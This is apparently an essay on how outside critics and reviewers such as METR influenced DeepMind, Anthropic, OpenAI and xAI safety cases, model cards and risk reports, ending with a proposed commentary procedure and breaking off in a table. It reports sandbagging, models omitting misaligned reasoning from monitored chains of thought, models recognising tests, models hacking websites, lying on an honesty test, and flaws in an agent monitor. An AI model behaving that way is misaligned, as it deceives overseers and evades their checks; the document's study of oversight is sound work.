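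A model's failure on a set of tests can be stronger evidence that it lacks the tested skills than that it is harmless in real use, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model without the skills would fail 95% of the time and a model with them would fail 20% of the time. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a failure raises the chance that the model lacks the skills from 50% to 83%. Now suppose a model that would be dangerous once engineers gave it tools and a memory would fail 70% of the time when tested without them, while a harmless model would fail 95% of the time. A failure then raises the chance that the model is harmless in real use from 50% to only 58%.

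DeepMind's tests mainly examined the model on its own, usually in a single session, while a deployed system also includes tools, stored information and human supervisors. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They found that only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim meaningful support and that two were weak evidence against it.

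These gradings involve a lot of judgement. The team published no numerical estimates because it thought they would be too subjective. The two members who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but did not find its results directly useful.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers listed defeaters and also wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the conclusion as a whole had not been established. They did not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause harm.

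The first counter-case concerns DeepMind's tests, which had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility. The reviewers added that industries with potentially catastrophic failures often require a failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing from the outside cannot demonstrate. A developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate. This is a fair warning about relying on tests alone, but it would apply to every safety case that does so and reveals little about the quality of DeepMind's.

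The second is more specific to DeepMind and concerns human oversight. The company had not described who would check the model's work, who could stop the model or how quickly. An AI can produce more output than people can review, and reviewers who have seen it do good work may check less carefully. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

The third counter-case concerns the systems and procedures around the model. Developers update models between major releases, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. A model used inside the company might also be able to tamper with the software that tests it. The reviewers wanted evidence about how DeepMind controls changes to its models, protects its test systems and gives safety staff the power to stop a deployment.

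### Research paper or deployment decision

DeepMind could reply that it published the safety case as research rather than as the basis for a deployment decision. In September 2025 it described its general approach to misalignment as exploratory. But it also cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors. The reviewers could not determine which purpose the safety case served, so they applied the standard for a deployment decision.

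If the document was only research, some of the critics' complaints are much weaker, because a paper that proposes a method doesn't need a full hazard log or a numerical risk target. The objections to the comparison with employees and to the tests would still apply, because they concern whether the argument is sound. DeepMind could have prevented the confusion with one sentence about the document's purpose.

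DeepMind does not seem to have replied publicly in the seven months since the review appeared, which is grade 1 on the outcome scale. It may have replied privately when it saw the draft. Other researchers have used the criticism. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts DeepMind's argument into a new safety case that relies mostly on controls over the AI. It notes that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an argument from inability alone, and finds a strong case for dropping the inability argument.

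The reviewers also got some credit, since *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* appears on the website of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They worried that public criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases. The worry is reasonable, because critics can find much less to attack in a vague assurance than in a safety case that sets out every step.

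### How the reviewers would run the next review

Much of the four person-months went on reconstructing things that DeepMind could have supplied, such as a description of the deployed system. The reviewers therefore recommend that a developer provide at least the following:

- the decision that the safety case supports, and whether it is a justification for deployment or a piece of research
- what the "system" includes, who will use it, and what they will let it do
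- how long the case should hold, and which changes would invalidate it
- the full design of the tests, including how staff chose the pass marks
- the parts of the argument that the developer considers weakest
- logs and examples showing that human oversight works in practice

They want a developer that must keep material secret to disclose that the material exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers. They also recommend listing the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive harsh criticism.

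The team mainly advises reviewers to form an independent view first, by working out how the system could cause harm before reading the developer's own analysis, and then to compare the two. It also favours several rounds of objection and reply over a single report.

The team's experience suggests that a few days of reading by several people might produce much of the benefit of a full analysis, which could then be reserved for cases that pass this first reading. After studying the method for about a week, the six members found on first reading many of the problems that they later developed in detail, and they could clearly see that the case was incomplete. With closer contact, they could have sent it back then and asked for the missing information.

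### Late and missing system cards

People don't need expertise in safety arguments to notice that a document is missing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to report on their models' risks and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing them.

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that one was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would come with the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its free users.

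Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, and added detailed test results on April 28. It reported significant improvements in areas such as hacking, but no dangerous level of ability. The update mentioned outside testers without naming them. Later technical reports didn't name them either, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

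On August 29 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from about 60 British legislators, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive. The legislators called the release a "breach of trust" and asked DeepMind to:

1. treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
2. publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models
3. name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do so

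DeepMind responded through the press the same day, saying it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also reported this position. DeepMind told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute, and that the institute received the model only after its release. These disclosures met part of the third demand, 142 days after Nolan and Kahn reported that Google would not answer direct questions about government testing.

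The new information also showed that the institute could not have influenced the decision to release, which was worse for DeepMind than the critics had known. They had complained that DeepMind would not say whether the institute was involved.

In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three private testers for Gemini 3 without being asked again. The company may have changed its practice because of the letter, or because it found that naming them did no harm. In its reply to the letter, it did not agree to the other two demands.

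PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London, although other companies also seemed to have broken their promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 (the date in Microsoft's *Grok 4* listing) without a card. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous abilities but gave no results.

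xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, which is 42 days after the release and 34 days after Nolan's article. It may have gone online later than that, since TIME wrote on August 29 that xAI had yet to release any safety report.

The delay mattered because for six weeks outsiders could not check whether xAI's safeguards matched the model's abilities. Grok 4 scored 60–71% on a test of practical virology on which human experts scored 22%. xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons and rated the overall risk as low. The model also contradicted its own beliefs in 43% of cases on a test that pressured it to lie.

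Some of xAI's most outspoken critics worked for its competitors. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked at a rival company, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. PauseAI UK is a committed opponent of current AI development, and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case gained a publication. Economic theory predicts these three kinds of critic when nobody pays for criticism. Their motives matter little when anyone can check the claim, as on PubPeer.

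### Regular critics and graded comparisons

A few commentators read these documents as they come out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a document of 186 pages, almost claim by claim. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he thanked the company for disclosing embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet, and agreed with several of its claims. He also made specific objections:

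- Anthropic relied partly on the argument that its monitoring would catch a badly misbehaving model. But it had run a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and it noticed only after problems at OpenAI prompted a review.
- It listed eight routes to catastrophe and explained why each was unlikely. Mowshowitz replied that a company prepares for the dangers on its own list, so success against those is poor evidence about dangers that nobody has listed.
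- It argued that it was somewhat likely to limit the harm from a widespread fault that it did not know about. He thought this unlikely, since a company can't easily limit harm from something it has failed to detect.

Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", and Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium". Neither rating has a strict definition, so this part of the dispute is hard to resolve. He also found that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in several places but kept its conclusions, much as DeepMind did with half of the defeaters. He could not evaluate some claims because he was an outsider. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review of this report.

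AI Lab Watch, another regular critic, has argued that companies often publish test results without explaining why those results mean a model is safe.

Graded comparisons cover more companies in less depth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

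The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, but they published their reasons and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Counting how many of those suggestions each company later adopted would be a much better test of influence than checking whether its overall score had risen. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments without publishing a log of changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a reasonable revision from a retreat.

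### A verdict from a thousand people

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

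A short verdict can reach far more people than a review of a 186-page report, and it can address a company's whole strategy, which a critic of one document may never mention. But it gives the company little to correct. Anthropic could fix a bad test or reword a claim without answering the charge that it should not be racing at all. A short verdict is likely to lead to a major change of course or none, whereas an itemised critique can also lead to small improvements.

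The verdict doesn't contradict Anthropic's first place in the ratings, since a company's written policy can be the best in its industry and still fall short of an absolute standard. Hendrycks, a director of the Center, was advising xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, in 2025. His advisory role is a reason to check the statement's claims independently, though it can't explain why so many other people signed.

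### Are missing documents easier to obtain than better arguments?

The table counts days from the first press criticism or the publication of the critique. A late card is grade 4 if it contains test results, because it adds evidence for a release the developer has already decided on.

| Criticism | Response | Days | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro has no card (April 2025) | Short card, then test results | 13, then 25 | 4 |
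| Grok 4 has no card (July 2025) | Card with test results | 34 | 4 |
| British legislators' letter (August 2025) | Named testers, denied any breach | Same day | 3 |
| Ratings of 12 safety policies (2025) | None known | – | 1 |
| Review of DeepMind's safety case (April 2026) | None known | – | 1 |
| Mowshowitz on Anthropic's risk report (2026) | None known | – | 1 |
| Center for AI Safety statement (November 2026) | Too recent to judge | – | – |

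Three more launches help test whether companies supply missing documents more readily than they repair weak arguments. OpenAI published a safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days late, according to TIME. It declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" (grade 2). Park (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 without a model card in July 2026. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated five days after the launch.

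Companies therefore eventually supplied the document in four of five cases. The cases about weak arguments are the DeepMind review, Mowshowitz's critique and a dispute over another xAI model. xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) six days after the Grok 4 card, so it had begun to produce the documents its critics wanted. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the new model gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time on the lying test, above the 50% limit in xAI's own safety framework. xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach. It wrote in the card that the result was not a serious concern, because it did not expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

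None of these three criticisms is known to have led to a repair. If the four successes were distributed at random among the eight cases, all four would be among the five cases of missing documents about 7% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but eight cases that journalists and bloggers happened to notice are far too few to establish it. Anthropic clarified an ambiguous threshold after readers complained in 2026, but this corrected only the wording. Developers may also improve later arguments without crediting the critics.

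The difference would make sense even if critics had little influence. A developer that has already run its tests can write them up with little effort, while fixing an argument may require new tests or a weaker conclusion. Google had also promised its card before the first critical articles appeared, so the critics may have sped up its publication or had no effect.

Legal duties will make the effect of criticism even harder to measure. California now requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated that December, states that it complies with the law.

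## Reviews of AI risk reports with access to company data

The critics of DeepMind, xAI and others worked from public documents. METR has had much more information when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, including unredacted drafts, internal test data and answers from staff. In exchange, it signed a nondisclosure agreement and let Anthropic check each review before publication.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
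|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, samples of test data, written answers, calls with staff | Check before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction | Detail in one minor objection |
| May 2026 | Automated research (February report) | Survey questions, notes on follow-ups, some monitoring results, internal review | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
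| October 2026 | Misaligned models (August report) | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Automated research (August report), with a separate assessment | Private report, internal metrics, about 15 interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### A mistake that came to light when METR asked

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the clearest case of access to company data changing a safety document. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring software scans this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them, in which case monitoring would detect less than Anthropic assumed.

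METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its review and asked the company to confirm or correct each one. One assumption was that training had not directly penalised the model for misaligned reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that any such penalty was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. This is a grade 4 response. The cause of the revision is unusually well documented because METR recorded its question, the new investigation and the changed text.

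The check had limits. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It also wanted to compare the answers with the recollections of employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one such employee by the time it published.

Anthropic made a second discovery while assembling files to share with METR. In August, staff noticed that the July 2026 search that found the three hacking incidents had missed some of the company's test records, and they found a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. METR had not yet raised any objections, so a count of its objections would not capture this effect.

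### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR received a draft on February 11 and sent its first review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR published a review of each version.

METR sorts its objections into three levels. A minor issue is very unlikely to affect the conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would likely affect the conclusion. METR has used the same levels in three reviews, so the effect of revision can be counted. The 2026 figures below come from counting the objections listed in METR's documents.

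| Review | Significant issues, before and after revision | Minor issues, before and after | METR's view of the conclusion | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | Agreed | 4 |
| March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | Agreed | 4 |
| May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | 3 |

Revisions therefore settled at least 21 of 55 objections, or 38%. The true number is somewhat higher, because METR's final 2025 list includes a few objections that it added during the process. The 2026 grades assume that Anthropic made the same changes to its public reports, as METR said it expected.

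This rate is much better than that for journal letters, but well below the 82% for reviewers' comments on unpublished manuscripts. Unlike a journal editor, METR could not refuse to publish.

Eight objections disappeared in March, all of which Anthropic could answer by rewriting text. Two were significant. METR had complained that Anthropic looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, although earlier stages could produce them too. METR had also wanted a clearer statement of the capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

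In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), five of the six significant issues that remained were harder to fix because they called for new evidence or a weaker claim. METR expected that the model could recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, in which case good behaviour in them would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. METR also wanted direct measurements of how well the model could reason without writing its reasoning down. For the sixth, METR asked Anthropic to state its assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards, which would have taken one sentence.

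The pattern from the case histories, in which institutions make the easy concession, mostly holds here too. Lack of time may partly explain this, since Anthropic had less than a week between METR's first review and the revised report, and a new experiment would have taken longer.

METR was "uncertain" about one of the report's four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident.

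That reason looks weaker in hindsight. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in a test that ran without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But neither METR nor, apparently, Anthropic knew about it in March, and how reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how thoroughly people have searched for them.

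### Objections settled in private

Anthropic resolved some of METR's objections by giving it information that wasn't in the report. METR had raised a significant issue about how Anthropic scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic then explained, among other things, that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of these. METR downgraded the issue to minor and published this part of the explanation.

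In another case, METR asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic gave it some information about the cause, and METR dropped the objection. METR published only that result, so readers never learned the cause and have to trust that the explanation was good.

Private information didn't always strengthen Anthropic's case. The company admitted that one of its tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

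### Sixteen people and one question

In the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to do its researchers' work. The model had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

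Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three said that a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five people and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

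METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had in fact never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the accurate summary was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR had made the same mistake in its March review. Before seeing the survey questions and the notes on the follow-ups, it wrote that all five had changed their answers.

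The survey's design matters more than correcting the count. Even a truly unanimous result would have been weak evidence that the risk was very low, for several reasons.

The answers were too coarse. All 16 people would have ticked "under 50%" whether they thought the chance that the model could replace a researcher was 40% or 0.1%.

The sample of 16 people was small. If one in ten of the company's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.185). Even with 16 negative answers, up to 17% of all researchers could have given a positive one, at the 95% confidence level.

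The company followed up only on positive answers. If 4 of the 16 respondents believe the model meets the threshold, 12 don't, and a quarter of each group ticks the wrong box after misreading the question, the first count is six positive answers, three from believers and three from people who misread. If the company then questions only those six, the three who misread will correct themselves and the count will drop to three. The company won't contact the believer who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. Questioning all 16 would give the correct count of four.

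METR also thought the survey's wording could have influenced people's answers. The survey's title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". People are also poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

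METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this conclusion, and after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone.

This makes METR's labels slightly misleading. A reader who sees issues labeled "significant" rather than "critical" may assume that the document largely supported its claim. METR meant that the claim was true for reasons the document didn't give. METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if Anthropic couldn't supply it.

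METR expected Anthropic to make only small changes, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR also asked for larger changes, which were a bigger sample, neutral wording, an option such as "<1%", and measurements that would show AI research speeding up before anyone had automated it. Revision did not settle the objection behind the last request, which was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, even though AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction.

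### Two versions of one estimate

By August 2026 that objection had become the main question. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's new risk report still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction. The public version said AI was significantly speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could compare this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026) compares the two passages in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than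 2".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how uncertain that guess was and that it fell only just short of a doubling of the pace of progress. This mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a warning sign, and the public wording placed the company below that threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 83 days after the report came out.

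On the same day METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for 11 weeks. Most of the team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The public part of the evidence leaves the size of the speed-up wide open, as figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show:

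| Analysis of benchmark scores | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A reader with only these numbers can't tell a slight speed-up from a near-tripling. METR had more evidence, but the evidence Anthropic redacted included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

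Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's wording to mean that the redacted evidence may strengthen the case for acceleration. That evidence does not necessarily settle the matter, because METR also noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's argument that the redacted details would help its competitors is believable, since they would all like to know which bottlenecks it had overcome. But in the disclosure models, arguments of this kind also let unnecessary secrecy pass as necessary.

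In March, METR assessed each of five redacted passages in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report. It found all five redactions reasonable on balance, but pointed out that one labelled as intellectual property was really just commercially sensitive, and that part of another could have been public. In November, by Brinsa's account, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

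### Did the review move the threshold?

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold applies to expected as well as observed speed-ups.

This is a changed conclusion, grade 5 on the outcome scale. The timing suggests that METR contributed to the change. METR had just said publicly that the threshold might already have been crossed in July, and METR's Ajeya Cotra had written that it looked crossed to her. A company preparing to sell shares would also have found it awkward to tell investors nothing about this.

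There is good reason to doubt that the review was decisive. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's published estimates had been rising for weeks, from at least 1.5 times in one system card to about 1.7 in a later one. In August, the company had acknowledged in its private report that the true figure might exceed 2. It would probably have reached the threshold soon even without METR's review.

Anthropic also sidestepped METR's criticism, which concerned the models of July, by giving a reason that concerned models it had yet to build. It accepted that the threshold applied without accepting that its August report had been wrong. The most likely effect of the review was an earlier, and perhaps more open, announcement. Outsiders can't confirm even that, because METR's staff had been talking to Anthropic's since August and may have influenced the decision long before anything was public.

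### From a veto to redactions

Anthropic's formal control over what METR may publish has loosened. In the 2025 pilot, they had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the text for confidential information and would not interfere with conclusions about safety. The reviews of March and May 2026 had more explicit terms. Anthropic could redact sensitive passages or veto the whole review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR wrote both times that it wanted to remove the veto.

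The veto lasted until the autumn, but it still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) because the reviewers had agreed their terms earlier. They saw only the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

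Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Six people received company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis the team publishes, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic said it could not publish commercially sensitive material, such as details of computing power and training, or material that would help malicious actors. METR may tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

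While Anthropic held a veto over what METR published, it removed almost nothing, but it removed a great deal once it no longer had one. This is probably because METR had moved on to more sensitive material. A reviewer who studies training metrics and forecasts could leak far more trade secrets than one who reads only the company's argument. Giving reviewers better access therefore doesn't always give the public better evidence, because readers may have to take more of the review on trust.

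Six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" companies' claims. She argued that there are no settled methods to audit against, and that nobody can develop them by relying on opaque judgements. Anthropic answered in its October announcement that it can't publish everything, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

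Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any assessment at all. He also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material, which would provide access to private data without relying on the company's goodwill.

A company can also limit a review by narrowing its scope. Anthropic and METR had planned for METR to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know that nobody outside the company has checked the split.

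### How independent METR is

In September 2026, SE Gyges questioned these arrangements in an essay titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR was fairly independent of Anthropic financially. It took no payment for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Personal ties were closer, as one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny notes that METR disclosed all of this.

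METR depends on Anthropic mainly for access. It can't review a company's private data without the company's permission, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Working on company hardware in company offices adds to this dependence, even if it improves the work.

METR's disclosures are more useful than a general assurance of independence, because experts rarely notice the allegiance effect in themselves. METR's team spent 11 weeks among Anthropic's staff, although nobody there was paying it to reach a particular answer. Its November conclusions also required a lot of judgement, which leaves more room for this bias.

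METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of the reviews that listed objections, and it never used its most serious label. Theory predicts this behavior from a critic who fears losing access, but an honest reviewer would also behave this way if the conclusions were right. In May, METR supported its agreement with its own tests and said plainly that the report had not justified its conclusion.

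The November review counts somewhat against the suspicion that reviewers soften their criticism to keep their access. Anthropic had by then given METR more access than ever before, and METR used it to say the company might have crossed its own warning threshold without recognizing it. METR also told readers how much evidence they weren't allowed to see. A reviewer mainly concerned with keeping its access could easily have agreed that the speed-up was below 2.

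Nobody can separate caution from honest agreement using METR's reviews alone. That would take a second reviewer with the same files and fewer ties.

Working with several companies at once should reduce METR's dependence on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one company withdrew from such an exercise, its absence would be noticeable because the others were taking part. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

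### OpenAI's list of advice taken and declined

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Since users can train away the safeguards on such models, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and argued that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" risk. Before the release, it asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method. They saw OpenAI's draft paper and some unpublished details, and could question its authors for an hour.

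The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported in the model card that it had acted on 11 of them:

| | Recommendations | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as high urgency | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Others | 10 | 2 (20%) |

OpenAI added training data and a new test on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and tried stronger software tools around the model. Its conclusion stayed the same, so this was a grade 4 response. OpenAI also seems to have prioritized the serious criticisms, unlike the authors who replied to critics in the *BMJ*.

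OpenAI explained its decision on each of the three urgent recommendations it didn't adopt. It declined to run every test with the strongest tools and repeated attempts, because earlier experiments had mostly shown little benefit. It kept a laboratory benchmark that reviewers wanted to exclude from the risk decision, because it considered an imperfect signal better than relying more heavily on the remaining tests. It reported more about how often the model refused to answer, but didn't extend the analysis to further versions of the model. Readers can dispute any of these reasons, which they couldn't do if the exchange had stayed in private correspondence.

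The list is also limited because OpenAI wrote it, chose how to summarise the advice, and gave no reasons for declining the eight less urgent recommendations. METR's paired reviews show the critic's side of the same process, with each objection in the critic's own words. A METR progress report (2025) mentions that METR later ran its own capability tests on the larger gpt-oss model, so it didn't have to rely only on OpenAI's account of what the model could do.

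In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected the system in use. METR has not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny.

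## How a commentary procedure for system cards and safety cases could work

No frontier developer seems to promise to answer outside critics. A procedure with such a promise could draw on journals that invite commentary, courts and METR's reviews. Nobody seems to have run a complete version for AI safety documents, and the evidence for its parts ranges from randomised experiments to guesswork.

### The steps

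An independent office would run the procedure and appoint an editor for each document. It could work as follows:

1. On the day of release, the developer publishes its safety claims as a numbered list, giving the evidence for each claim and the decision that depends on it. The office's standard list of questions determines which topics the claims must cover.
2. The developer gives the office the full text and publishes a log of redactions, with the length of each removed passage and the reason for removing it.
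3. The office chooses two critics and pays them a fixed fee. One reads the full text under a confidentiality agreement, and the other reads only what the public can see.
4. Within 10 working days, the critics separately submit objections. Each objection names the claim it concerns and has a grade for severity.
5. Within another 15 working days, the developer replies to every objection and states what it will change.
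6. Within another 5, the editor, whose name is public, decides whether each reply is adequate and gives reasons. If a serious objection has no adequate reply, the editor marks the claim "not established".
7. The office publishes the objections, replies and decisions, with a record of every change between versions of the document. Unresolved objections carry over to the developer's next model.

The whole process takes six weeks, half the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

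| Part of the procedure | Kind of evidence for it | What is still a guess |
|---|---|---|
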